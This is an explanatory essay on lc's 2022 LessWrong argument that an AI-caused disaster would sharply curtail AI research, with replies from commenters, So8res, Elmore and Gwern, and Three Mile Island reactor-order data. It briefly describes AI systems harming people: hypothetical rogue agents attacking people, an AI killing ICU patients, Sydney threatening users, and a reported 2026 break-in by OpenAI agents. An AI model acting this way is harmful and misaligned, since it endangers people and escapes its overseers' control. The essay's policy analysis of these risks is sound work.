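# lc's argument that a major AI lab disaster would sharply curtail AI research

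## What lc argued in June 2022

People who worry about advanced AI have argued for years about what would make governments restrain it. One hope is that a terrible but survivable AI accident would frighten the public and lead legislators to act before a worse system arrives. An AI-caused event that could alert people to larger dangers without causing human extinction is usually called a warning shot. People who share most of the same fears about AI disagree, often sharply, about whether a warning shot would slow research at all.

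lc (2022), in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, argued that it would, at least "if a lab causes a major disaster", as the rest of the title has it. lc is the pseudonym of a user of LessWrong, a forum for essays on rationality and on the risks of AI, and posted the piece there on 14 June 2022. It takes about two minutes to read. Much of the detail comes from lc's replies to the comments underneath.

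Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The leading AI companies openly say they want to build it. *The Problem*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of such systems, describes their goal as AI that can do whatever a human can, from theoretical physics to dealing with other people. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else. Timelines are forecasts of how long it will take to build AGI, so an event that lengthens timelines delays AGI.

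lc also leaves "curtailed" loosely defined. It is best read as a large, lasting fall in AI research imposed by law, cost or public pressure. Hearings, lawsuits and extra paperwork don't qualify. Almost everything in the argument depends on attribution, meaning the public and official conclusion that a particular AI system and its maker caused a disaster, though lc never uses the word.

### The comparison with COVID-19

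lc was answering a piece of pessimism that the COVID-19 pandemic had made popular. The immediate prompt was a tweet by the writer David Chapman, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had just retweeted. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and is probably the best-known advocate of the view that AGI will kill everyone. In lc's paraphrase, the reasoning goes as follows. People expect a public AI disaster to turn opinion against AI research and to produce calls for serious safety work. But COVID-19 killed several million people and cost the world more than a year's economic output, and governments came out of it treating pandemics as something to ignore. An AI disaster should therefore change just as little.

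The wording of that passage is lc's own. A commenter, jonmenaster, pointed out that the post credited it to Yudkowsky, although the linked tweet was Chapman's and did not say exactly that. lc corrected the name and added that Yudkowsky had said similar things. Another commenter, Botahamec, had never encountered the argument before. So lc may have been answering a slightly neater argument than the one people actually made, though the step from COVID-19 to AI is a natural one, and at least one person in the thread went on to defend a version of it.

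lc concedes a good deal at the outset, professing roughly the same opinion of American government, media and politics as Chapman and Yudkowsky, which is to say a low one. Nothing in the argument requires wise officials or voters who understand alignment. lc's claim is that foolish and vindictive institutions would still hit AI research hard, because an AI disaster would give them somebody to hit.

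### Why a culprit matters

The precedent lc prefers is nuclear power in the United States. Activists said for years that it was unsafe. In lc's telling, nuclear scientists replied that the activists were amateurs who had got their ideas from television, and that a meltdown could not happen. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody can show that the accident killed any particular person. Even so, lc writes, the activists won regulation so heavy that new American plants stopped making economic sense, whatever improvements engineers made. This is a strong causal claim, and lc doesn't argue for it.

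lc argues that a nuclear accident drew a bigger response than a pandemic, despite being the smaller event, because a pandemic is a natural phenomenon. When people die of a disease, there are institutional failures to complain about, but they are boring. A nuclear accident gives the public, the press and the government an industry to use as a scapegoat. An AI disaster would also provide a scapegoat, and an unusually convenient one, since Google and Facebook were already popular targets in 2022. lc finds it naive to imagine those companies emerging unscathed from a crisis on the scale of COVID-19.

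The prediction in the title follows from this. lc writes that if the media had been able to blame a big technology company's AI lab for millions of deaths, AI research would have nearly shut down, and perhaps much of venture capital too. The official response might be mostly for show, but it would still impose enormous burdens on any new organisation that looked to a bureaucrat as if it wanted to build something similar.

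lc raises a case that is awkward for this theory, gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more transmissible or more dangerous in order to study them. Humans do this work in identifiable laboratories, and a pandemic had just given everyone a reason to fear it. Yet American gain-of-function laboratories escaped the treatment that lc predicts for AI labs. lc explains this by saying that COVID-19 did not come from those laboratories, and that the public is not aware enough to conclude that they are dangerous anyway. When the commenter frontier64 asked what reason there was to believe the first claim, lc jokingly replied that it didn't come from the United States.

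The explanation fits the rest of the theory but also creates a difficulty for it. If people punish culprits and pay little attention to categories of risk, then the severity of the response depends on how clearly someone is to blame, and hardly at all on how dangerous the technology is. A commenter called burmesetheater raised this problem, writing that there is a significant probability that COVID-19 was not natural, but that the story is too complicated, with no single obvious point of failure, for would-be activists to do much with it. An AI failure could be just as unclear, and powerful people have more reason to protect AI than they had to protect virology. Donald Hobson likewise distinguished between an AI causing a disaster and everyone quickly learning that it had.

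The commenter Bucky listed several differences between pandemics and meltdowns besides natural origin. A country can prevent meltdowns at home by banning reactors, whatever its neighbours do, while pandemics cross borders. Voters don't see what they lose when rules hold back an industry's growth, but pandemic preparedness takes public money. The anti-nuclear lobby seemed far larger than any lobby for preparedness, meltdowns look easier to prevent, and American institutions may have been stronger in 1979. Some of these differences suggest a forceful response to an AI disaster and others don't. Botahamec proposed another difference, that people may tolerate rules that bind only companies but resist rules that change their own lives. This would support lc's conclusion, but for a different reason from lc's.

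lc admitted that Bucky's was a better explanation than the one in the post, and then offered a revised version. Voters do not really expect their government to solve pandemics. Towards meltdowns they have something close to zero tolerance, because a meltdown seems like a thing that should never happen. If something goes wrong with AGI, lc predicted, the public will put it in the second category and demand that the government act, and in practice that will mean blaming the companies and wrecking their ability to publish or finish relevant research. This is a sturdier argument than the original. It turns on what people think their government owes them, and it can survive the discovery that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory.

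lc expects the reaction to an AI catastrophe to resemble the US reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which was large, long-lived and partly misdirected, and expects politicians to do plenty of counterproductive things. After those attacks, the United States created a new airport-screening agency and the Department of Homeland Security, gave its intelligence agencies far more money and latitude, and fought a war in the wrong country. The analogy supports the prediction of a big response better than that of a restrictive one, because government agencies grew after 2001 and lc's argument depends on AI laboratories shrinking.

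### How much lc was claiming

lc does not expect any of this to happen. The prediction is conditional, and lc thinks the condition unlikely, because a misaligned AI with enough influence to cause a disaster on that scale would probably also be in a position to kill everybody. lc only sympathises with people who hope that whatever DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is building will turn out botched enough to kill ten million people instead of the whole species, and that humanity might then get a second chance.

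Nor does lc promise that humanity would use the chance well. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, commented that a warning shot would not suddenly turn a civilisation that was failing badly at alignment into one that handled it reasonably. lc agreed outright, and doubted that civilisation could handle so hard a problem even if it tried. (Bensinger's sense of the term is fairly narrow. In a later reply under *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, Bensinger defined a warning shot as an event in which people perceive AI to have caused a very large amount of destruction. That builds attribution into the word and leaves out small incidents.)

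Bensinger also objected that the title was too confident. Bensinger thought that nobody knows what would happen, and that a warning shot could plausibly lengthen or shorten timelines. The complaint is fair, because lc gives no probability or time period and never says how large a fall in research would count as substantial. A sympathetic reader could call the prediction right after anything from a new licensing office to a moratorium. lc did change the title a couple of times, but to make clear that the disaster had to come from AI, after Evan R. Murphy had taken the post to be about disasters in general.

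lc came closest to giving a measure of these imposing costs when a commenter called TekhneMakre asked what they would look like. lc said that at the weak end they would resemble the process biotech companies go through to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medicines, and at the strong end what a new nuclear fusion startup would face. Drug companies under the FDA still do a great deal of research, so similar rules might leave AI labs slower and poorer but still in business. The word "curtailment" clearly applies only towards the fusion end of this wide range.

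In reply to burmesetheater, lc also described how a survivable disaster might happen, but said it probably wouldn't. In this scenario, Google, Facebook or another large company releases an agent, meaning an AI that takes actions by itself. The agent is middling at war games but cannot do creative machine learning research. Customers install it in household devices, critical infrastructure or military equipment. It turns out to have bad goals, or to behave badly in some unusual situation, and a group of these agents openly attacks and kills many people.

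lc explains the aftermath mostly through incentives. Everyone can see which company marketed and sold the product, so the bereaved direct their anger at its engineers. Politicians have no personal stake in protecting the company, so they compete to condemn it most visibly and argue over which party saw the disaster coming. Journalists spin the story to suit their own politics by painting their opponents as friends of Big Tech, and few of them have a motive to defend the engineers. The company closes all its AI research, at a minimum. Congress passes laws drafted by lobbyists and consultants, one or two of whom might care about alignment, and AI gets its own equivalent of the FDA.

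lc allowed that this was perhaps one timeline among many, but thought it fell into place without many critical assumptions. It makes more of them than that. The limit on the agent's abilities is there to get around lc's own doubt about survivable disasters: the agents must be good enough at fighting to kill many people and too weak to finish the job. They must also rebel in public, and they must come from one identifiable seller. With those details fixed, attribution is nearly automatic, and the competition among politicians is easy to believe in. An agent that several firms had modified, or one that did its damage through a power grid whose operators had also been careless, would give the same politicians much more to argue about.

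### Whether anyone could enforce it

TekhneMakre doubted that a ban on AI research would work, even if legislators were angry enough to pass one. Outlawing every large cluster of GPUs, the general-purpose chips that train AI systems, would also destroy a lot of computing unrelated to AI, while a narrower ban would let developers disguise their AI work as something else. lc agreed that a full ban would do this damage but denied that the damage would stop Congress, which had in effect made the same sacrifice of growth with nuclear power.

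TekhneMakre then suggested that the rules would in practice fall on organisations. DeepMind could no longer advertise itself as an AI lab or publish its results, and would have to work in secret or move somewhere more permissive. lc agreed, adding that DeepMind would probably be the lab that had caused the disaster and so would no longer exist. lc thought some of the burdens might even do good, since a careful lab ought to have tighter operational security anyway. lc also found it not implausible that a ban would be enforced abroad by military force if AI had killed more than a million young people.

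But lc did not think a worldwide ban was necessary. If the relevant researchers are citizens or residents of the United States or the United Kingdom, and no other country can bring them together in the same way, then laws in those two countries would have an outsized effect on progress everywhere. lc cited the FDA as evidence, which in lc's view holds back medicine worldwide despite having no authority outside America. lc also argued that moving banned work abroad rarely succeeds for anything more complicated than narcotics, partly because the work loses its Google funding. lc said that light pressure from the world's medical establishment was enough to send Chinese scientists to jail when they were caught doing questionable gene editing.

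TekhneMakre came some way towards this, granting that a ban could break up the conspicuous labs and cause a temporary slowdown, though not much of one. The rest of TekhneMakre's reply is a list of reasons why AI is harder to suppress than reactors or pathogens:

- It is hard to say what counts as AI. A detector can find uranium, but a ban on a type of organisation is largely a ban on branding, and researchers can recruit under another name.
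- Anyone can order GPUs, in any quantity, and a large and varied economy depends on making them.
- Source code and ideas copy freely, and the field has a strong habit of sharing them.
- A talented person can learn the subject alone on a laptop, without anyone knowing, and public benchmarks will show which methods are working.
- AI looks like the next superweapon. Governments regulated nuclear plants, but they had also raced one another to build thousands of warheads.

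The last item is the most damaging to lc's case. The others describe people evading the state, which a determined state can act against. But a government that wants the weapon for itself may exempt its own programmes from the rules it imposes on Google. burmesetheater drew the same lesson from nuclear history, where military uses had escaped serious regulation, and imagined a future in which the public is barred from buying GPUs while the labs keep working towards AGI.

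Earlier in the same exchange, lc made a concession that fits poorly with the post's title. TekhneMakre had said that banning things resembling the cause of one big accident would do little to slow AGI. lc replied that in practice it might not, but that it would probably extend timelines "a little", depending on how long the world had before the really major accidents. So research at famous American companies could collapse without much changing when AGI arrives. The post is much more convincing about the collapse in research than about the effect on AGI's arrival.

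The commenter anonymousaisafety argued that the effect of regulation depends on what AGI needs. If anyone can build AGI in a living room on a ten-year-old laptop, regulation will be hard to enforce, much as legal bans on strong encryption have not kept teenagers from using encrypted messaging apps. If AGI needs specialised hardware that only very large corporations can afford, regulation will be surprisingly effective, as it has been against new American reactors. Nicholas Kross said that lc's post had changed their mind, provided that AI depends on scaling up and the disaster leaves a government in place. MSRayne said that governments would have to seize GPU factories all over the world and either license the chips or stop production, and that even then people would look for other hardware.

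Nine days before lc's post, Yudkowsky (2022) argued in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, that humanity cannot simply decide not to build AGI. He wrote that GPUs are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so within two years of the first actor gaining the ability to destroy the world, five more will have it. Restraint by the powerful, in his view, only delays the end. lc started a comment thread on that passage, where ArthurB argued that few actors were in the lead and that delays of a couple of years here and there could add up to real progress if somebody spent the time on alignment. lc replied that delay was useful at least for increasing lc's own life expectancy.

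### A wager with numbers in it

Elsewhere in the comments on *AGI Ruin*, two other people argued over almost the same prediction and, unlike lc, attached numbers to it. A commenter called SurvivalBias asked whether a misaligned AI might fail catastrophically, kill between ten thousand and a billion people, and scare the survivors into stifling AI with regulation, as they had done with nuclear technology. Yonatan Cale asked whether such an event would make every known lab stop research for even one month, and expected that it would not.

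SurvivalBias's estimates applied only to a catastrophe with an immediate, graphic death toll of at least one million, in or near the developed world, that everyone was certain AI had caused. A disaster whose origin stayed as uncertain as that of COVID-19 would not qualify. If a catastrophe met these conditions, SurvivalBias put the chance of a halt to nearly all seriously dangerous AI work at more than 75% for at least a month and more than 50% for at least a year.

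Cale proposed a $20 bet, mainly for fun. SurvivalBias would win if all the major labs stopped for a month any research that brought AGI closer. Cale named DeepMind, OpenAI, Facebook's researchers and China. Including China is a problem for lc's belief that American and British law would be enough. SurvivalBias saw little point in formally betting on something that would probably not happen within thirty years, but was willing to accept. SurvivalBias wanted a ban on training models above a certain size to count as a win even if theoretical work continued, because inspectors can look for huge collections of GPUs more easily than they can check every researcher's laptop.

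Even a year's halt would not amount to curtailment if the labs then went back to work, so these odds are for something milder than what lc predicted. They are useful mainly because they show how much SurvivalBias, who was on lc's side, thought the labs' response would depend on attribution. For the bet, SurvivalBias proposed that the leaders of the relevant countries, including the United States and China, each have to state publicly that an unaligned AI had caused the catastrophe. If the verdict came only from a panel of 200 world experts, SurvivalBias expected Facebook and China to reject it, and agreed with Cale that the labs would not pause for even a month.

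## The case that a disaster would change little, or make things worse

Some people who reject lc's conclusion doubt that governments would respond usefully to a warning shot, but lc never said they would. Others expect a strong response and think it would do damage. The most serious objection to lc's argument is that the public might never agree that AI had caused the disaster, which would leave politicians with nobody to punish.

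### COVID-19 as a practice run

Nate Soares (So8res on LessWrong), then the executive director of MIRI, made a more careful version of the COVID-19 argument than the one lc had answered. It appeared in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), four months after lc's post. In early 2021, Soares had been advising people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that takes AI risk seriously. He told them to do everything possible to make governments sane about biological risks, because the pandemic was a practice run for AI. He argued that if the world could not agree to ban gain-of-function research just after a pandemic that had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, it would not agree on AI, which is much harder.

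Gain-of-function research should be easier to curtail than AI research. Governments often fund it themselves, so they could stop paying, and So8res described the force behind it as half a dozen researchers who think it's cool and might be helpful. AI has enormous commercial forces behind it, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe from it is murkier and more abstract. Yet even in the easier case, So8res wrote, people who tried to improve pandemic policy had achieved approximately nothing.

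So8res considered two reasons for hope. Perhaps AI will go well with only small and imprecise help from governments, a view So8res reported not really understanding. Or perhaps governments listen to senior advisers, but effective altruists were still too junior after only a few years of work on pandemics. So8res had some sympathy with this second view, but wanted to hear why reasonable people would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

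Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that COVID-19 is only one example, and that governments are big, diverse and crazy, and can be competent at one task while failing at an easier one. This left him some hope, perhaps 10%, that governments would behave sanely about AGI, and he asked for cases where they had handled something that looked harder than COVID-19. Kaj Sotala remembered that the researcher Anders Sandberg had once looked into this and concluded that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. For example, chemical weapons are not very effective in modern war, industry found good substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and few people were keen to clone humans.

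Sandberg's rule suggests that AI would be hard to ban, since a great many people want it. But the rule doesn't explain the COVID-19 case, since by So8res's own account almost nobody wants gain-of-function research and governments still haven't banned it. A commenter, Mau, offered nuclear weapons as a better example for Kokotajlo's side, because many countries would have liked to have them and yet they have spread very slowly. LawrenceC answered that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb and had the power to pressure them. Mau thought that a salient warning shot might give the United States and China a similar reason to discourage risky AI.

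Vaniver replied to Kokotajlo that failing at things that seem easy is surely some evidence about things that seem hard. Mau accepted that, but said it fell well short of showing that policy could not work. This seems about right, because one failure should lower expectations of governments but isn't enough to establish a general rule about them.

None of this directly contradicts lc, who predicts only that governments would respond forcefully. So8res doubts that the response would be competent. Both would be right if Congress wrecked DeepMind out of spite without bringing the alignment problem any closer to a solution.

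Governments did not respond forcefully to gain-of-function research after COVID-19, which is awkward for lc's argument. lc's explanation is that nobody could show that the laboratories caused the pandemic. Roko made the same argument under So8res's post and expected significant action if strong technical evidence of a laboratory origin appeared. When Fabian Schimpf suggested that officials had not seen COVID-19 as a warning about laboratories, Rob Bensinger replied that governments had also neglected vaccine technology, which protects people wherever a virus comes from. Bensinger added that going from a possible laboratory leak to a definite one takes a much smaller mental leap than going from an early, limited AI accident to the danger of a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. This is a strong reply to the claim that governments act sensibly. It has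 less force against lc's argument, which relies on voters wanting someone to blame, because a shortage of vaccine factories doesn't give them a culprit.

By August 2025, Yudkowsky and So8res had moved slightly closer to lc's view. The website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a page called *Will there be warning shots?*, which repeats the argument about gain-of-function research and then offers a precedent for the opposite result. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States toppled the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some American officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Politicians might likewise use a minor AI catastrophe to get a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in governments around the world are already prepared and waiting. lc's story needs only angry voters and ambitious politicians, so the kind of law they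 end up with is mostly a matter of chance.

### Changing the labs without a law

Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, both alignment researchers, thought So8res had put too much weight on governments. Hubinger was unsure that warning shots would ever occur, but his main hope had always been that they would change the behaviour of big labs already sensitive to AI risk, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Shah thought of a warning shot as an event that makes it clear the risk is real. He thought more people would then work on alignment, and people inside the companies could more easily get the safety techniques they wanted adopted.

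This is a reasonable answer to So8res, since a company can change its priorities without waiting for Congress. But it gives lc very little support, because a lab that moved half its staff to safety work after an accident might still do as much research as before. The two hopes can even conflict, because the lab best placed to learn from an accident is the one that had it, and lc expects that lab to close.

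A play-money prediction market, *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, covered something close to Hubinger's version. It would resolve yes only if a single event made several major AI organisations sharply change direction and put substantially more effort into alignment. At one point, traders put the chance at 18%. Neither gradual changes of attitude nor a shift at one company counted, so this figure is little evidence about the slower influence that Shah had in mind.

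### When the response does harm

Under lc's post, Bensinger quoted an older Facebook text that lists reasons for thinking a warning shot could leave the world worse off. Several depend on regulation being uneven. The places with the strictest regulation may also have the most safety-conscious developers, so a crackdown could slow careful researchers much more than reckless ones. Bensinger thought DeepMind, the front-runner at the time, was far from careful enough but unusually willing to think about the risk, so if some shock knocked it out of the lead, its replacement would probably be worse. Jackson Wagner similarly argued that delay can leave less careful projects in front.

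Another argument is that a disaster would frighten people without giving them the understanding needed to steer AI in a good direction, which often takes years to acquire. Frightened people rush, reason badly and fall out with their allies. Some may understand the subject better later, but by then the first reaction may have entrenched bad laws and habits. Bensinger also expected machine learning researchers to resent a public backlash and turn against the whole idea of AI safety. Another commenter added that once a subject has laws, people stop thinking about it morally and treat whatever is legal as good, so safety would become one more form to fill in before getting a grant.

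Bensinger's last main reason is that a disaster might have the opposite effect from the one lc predicted, by convincing everyone that AI is immensely powerful and that they need to invest much more in it. Governments might ban private AI and then build it themselves, which Bensinger thought would probably go worse than the status quo. Under So8res's post, jacob_cannell gave the historical example of physicists persuading Western governments that an atomic bomb was possible, after which those governments built one as fast as they could.

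The list rests on a general argument that a good outcome needs many things to be right at once, so a large, undirected change is more likely to spoil something already right than to fix something wrong. One reader objected that a warning shot is specific, useful evidence, not random noise. Bensinger agreed that warning shots are not random, but said that if they have a large effect, it may be in unexpected directions. The argument depends on some things already being right, so it is much weaker for someone who thinks the leading labs are all reckless.

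LawrenceC and ChristianKl's exchange about breaking up large technology companies is a good example of how a punitive response could misfire. LawrenceC found it encouraging that many American senators already wanted to break them up, since governments find it easiest to do what they were already inclined to do. ChristianKl replied that exactly the opposite was needed, because several smaller companies would race each other harder, while one merged company could afford to spend more on safety. LawrenceC had met AI policy people on both sides of the question. Breaking up Google is the sort of punishment that lc's vindictive Congress might choose.

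Bensinger could imagine a helpful warning shot, in which a narrow AI system (one built for a limited job) caused a huge accident 20 to 40 years before AGI. Serious technical people would then find it easier to talk about frightening outcomes, and AGI might be delayed by five years. But the accident would also have to avoid making the public discussion stupider, and Bensinger did not expect anything like this to happen.

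In another discussion, Bensinger defined a warning shot as an event about as sudden as the 2001 attacks and at least a tenth as shocking, tragic and deadly, which would mean around three hundred deaths. Bensinger gave a 12% chance that one would ever occur. If one happened in 2023, and AGI would otherwise arrive in 2050 with a 1% chance of going well, Bensinger guessed an 85% chance that the warning shot would have no major effect on those prospects, a 12% chance that it would make them a lot worse and a 3% chance that it would make them a lot better. That makes major harm four times as likely as major benefit. Bensinger called these probabilities super unreliable. They also concern humanity's chances of survival, and a government could shut down a great deal of research in the 2020s without changing the odds for 2050.

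lc can accept most of this, having already expected counterproductive laws and a poor showing on alignment. Most of the harms on Bensinger's list require a response large enough to hurt somebody, so they presuppose something like the reaction lc predicts. The disagreement that remains is over whether more investment would swamp the restrictions, and over what a few years of delay are worth.

### Whether people would blame AI

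The arguments so far assume that people know what happened. In a comment on lc's post, Donald Hobson gave the example of a nuclear detonation whose cause people dispute. An AI might have caused it, but many governments would have reasons to prefer another explanation.

In May 2025, Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, described a hypothetical disaster that leaves the public less worried about AI. An AI runs the machines in many intensive-care units and decides that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients were dead. It kills several thousand people, using different methods in different places, and the news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, while lawyers look for whatever explanation protects their clients. One family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the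 public has either settled on another explanation or lost interest. The AI industry may suppress the finding, and some people may argue about whether those patients should have been on life support. When something similar happens again, people worry less because they have heard it before.

Elmore's investigators are probably too slow. If thousands of patients died in hospitals that all used the same system, somebody would investigate the supplier closely. But the example shows how much lc's scenario depends on its details. lc imagined agents from one well-known company openly attacking people, whereas Elmore's AI has no reason to reveal itself, and everyone near the scene has a reason to blame something else.

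According to Elmore, an effective warning shot must give people evidence that they already know would confirm that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action. It must also be quick to recognise and point them to something they should do next. Her own example is ChatGPT, which caused no disaster. She already had firm ideas about what it would mean for a computer to talk like a person, so seeing one do it for the first time was enough to make her leave her job and, some months later, start PauseAI US. By her account, she had done most of the thinking beforehand, so she wants campaigners to persuade people now instead of waiting for a disaster to do it.

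Her conditions are stricter than necessary for lc's argument. Bereaved families do not need a theory of AI risk to hate a company, and the politicians in lc's argument need only the families' votes. A theory matters more in deciding whether to punish one firm or restrain the whole field. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed under So8res's post that people would say an AI warning shot happened because one company's chief executive was evil, and that it showed nothing more general about AI. lc expects a culprit to move the public to act. Habryka worries that punishing the culprit could also satisfy the public, leaving the rest of the industry to carry on as before. lc never really explains why the blame would spread from the guilty company to its competitors.

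In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the essayist Gwern argues that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw about an event, not something they can observe. Gwern uses the term more narrowly than most, for an event in which nothing bad happened. If soldiers at a checkpoint fire over a car and then kill the driver, the fatal shot isn't called a warning shot. So people who promise to worry about AI once there is a warning shot are promising only to worry once something convinces them. A near miss will alarm one person, while another will say that no harm was done and the danger must have been exaggerated.

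Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened its users in 2023. Everyone knew that Sydney could not carry out the threats, so people found them funny, made memes and songs out of them, and got used to them. Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug to patch. Gwern compares this with industrial accidents, where investigators usually find a long series of earlier faults that the people in charge learned to ignore because the faults had no immediate consequences.

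The same split appeared in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot, while Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, saw self-serving hype that was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Gwern's argument fits incidents like this well. It applies much less to the disaster lc imagines, which kills millions and which Gwern would not call a warning shot.

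A LessWrong analysis from the second half of 2026 tries to predict which events would work as warning shots. It grades possible events on whether they are likely, early enough, visceral, sudden and surprising, whether people would attribute them to AI, and whether they would lead to hostility to AI development or enthusiasm for it. Having a policy ready to adopt also matters, but the analysis leaves this out of the grading because it depends little on the event.

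A pandemic that somebody created with an AI's help would shock people, but it would be hard to blame on AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from and where the 1918 influenza started. The pathogen might show no sign that AI helped to design it. The AI company might have deleted the relevant conversations or might prefer to hide them, and a careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts and models. Even if investigators established AI's role, people would probably want more AI to develop treatments and watch for the next outbreak. Yudkowsky and So8res make the same point in the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they imagine the labs saying that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and asking to be left alone to build a better defence.

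Military uses of AI are also poor candidates for a disaster that would curtail research. The American armed forces have been adding AI to their targeting systems since 2017, so the public may never notice a change, and officers who see the results mostly want more. Pictures of armed robots are frightening, but people may blame the police department or the manufacturer rather than AI research. Ukraine's generals credit robots with cutting casualties by up to 30%, which is a strong argument for buying them.

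A cyberattack on critical infrastructure looks more promising, since investigators can sometimes detect AI agents by how fast they work. According to the analysis, disruption to daily life impresses people more than technical skill does. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, never touched the pipeline's control systems, but it caused fuel shortages and panic buying. Here too the likely response is to buy more AI for defence, and if a hostile country was behind the attack, it would take the blame.

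The analysis concludes that there may quite plausibly never be a warning shot that produces an appropriate response. That conclusion depends a lot on its choice of cases. In nearly all of them, a person decides to use AI for harm or for war, so some of the blame can fall on that person, a police force or a foreign government rather than on the AI company. The analysis leaves for future work the AI systems that act on their own, which are the ones lc was writing about. It also counts a response as appropriate only if it would help prevent human extinction, which is a much higher standard than a large fall in research.

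### Two attempts at a number

Two people who commented on So8res's post in 2022 tried to estimate how much warning shots would help. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, asked how likely it was that one or more warning shots would turn a future that was otherwise heading for doom into a flourishing one. Lifland broke this into four steps:

- a 75% chance that at least one warning shot happens
- a 50% chance that people working on alignment, or effective altruists more widely, have a good plan for reacting to it
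- a 35% chance that they have enough influence to get the plan carried out
- a 5% chance that the plan then makes the difference between doom and a good future

These multiply to about 0.66%, which Lifland thought was pretty high for a single way of reducing AI risk. The 75% is high partly because Lifland did not require the event to resemble the dangers alignment researchers fear most, as long as it scared people about AI and somebody had a plan ready.

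Thomas Larsen gave a warning shot less than a 10% chance of happening. If one happened, Larsen put the chance at about 80% that civilisation would move resources into alignment and become more cautious about making AI more capable. If civilisation did this, Larsen gave a 70% chance that it would be enough to solve alignment and deploy a safe AGI in time. Larsen did not multiply these figures, but together they give less than about a 5.6% chance for the whole sequence.

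The gap is far wider once a warning shot has happened. Larsen's figures then imply a 56% chance of success, and Lifland's imply about 0.9%. Part of the difference arises because Lifland counted only worlds that were doomed without a warning shot, a condition Larsen did not set. Most of the rest comes from different views of how hard alignment is and who has to change. Lifland's path to success depends on a small community getting its plan adopted. Larsen thought the machine learning community mattered more than government and would be easier to shift. Larsen also expected OpenAI to move most of its resources to alignment. By Larsen's count, it had about 100 people improving capabilities and 30 working on alignment.

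Habryka did not believe the count of 30, because he did not know anywhere near that many people at OpenAI who were working on stopping AI from killing everyone, and he offered to bet against the 80%. Even if Larsen had won that bet, it would not have settled lc's question, because a lab can move researchers from capabilities to alignment without any law, public anger or fall in the total amount of AI research.

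## What Three Mile Island, COVID-19 and 11 September 2001 show

No AI disaster has killed millions, so both sides predict the public's reaction from other disasters. lc relies most on Three Mile Island. lc is right that the accident led to much heavier regulation, but most of the collapse in reactor orders that lc blames on it happened before the accident.

### What the accident changed

The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes a fairly small fault that the operators misunderstood. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor core. The reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure but then stuck open. Instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed, so nobody realised that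 cooling water was escaping as steam. The operators turned off the main coolant pumps, which had started to vibrate, and cut back the emergency water because the system seemed to be filling up. Without enough cooling water, part of the core melted.

About two million people near Three Mile Island received an average extra radiation dose of roughly 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. Several large studies found negligible health effects.

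The regulatory response was far out of proportion to this. The NRC imposed new requirements for plant equipment, operator training and emergency planning, and put at least two resident inspectors at every plant. It also issued no operating licences for ten months, according to *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study by the US Energy Information Administration. The NRC later judged, in its *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*, that no other single event had affected nuclear regulation as much.

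In 1979 the NRC treated the accident at Three Mile Island as evidence about every operator's reactors, and its new rules covered the whole industry. This gives some support to lc's assumption that blame would spread beyond the guilty company. But the NRC already existed and licensed every plant, so angry voters didn't have to get a new agency created first.

### The orders had already stopped

lc also claims that this regulation is why Americans stopped building nuclear plants. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* gives the relevant figures by year:

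| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits issued |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

Utilities ordered 108 reactors in the three years to 1974 and only 13 in the next four. Annual orders had fallen by 95% from their peak before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Of the 124 cancellations that the agency counted up to 2003, 53 came before 1979. These figures don't include postponements. By the end of September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors that they had already ordered, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

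The main reason was that utilities no longer expected to need so much electricity. Until 1973 they forecast that peak demand would grow by about 7% a year or more, which meant doubling their capacity in a decade. Then the Arab oil embargo raised energy prices and the economy slowed. By 1982 regional forecasts ranged from 1.8% to 4.2% a year. High interest rates also made it harder to borrow for plants that took many years to build.

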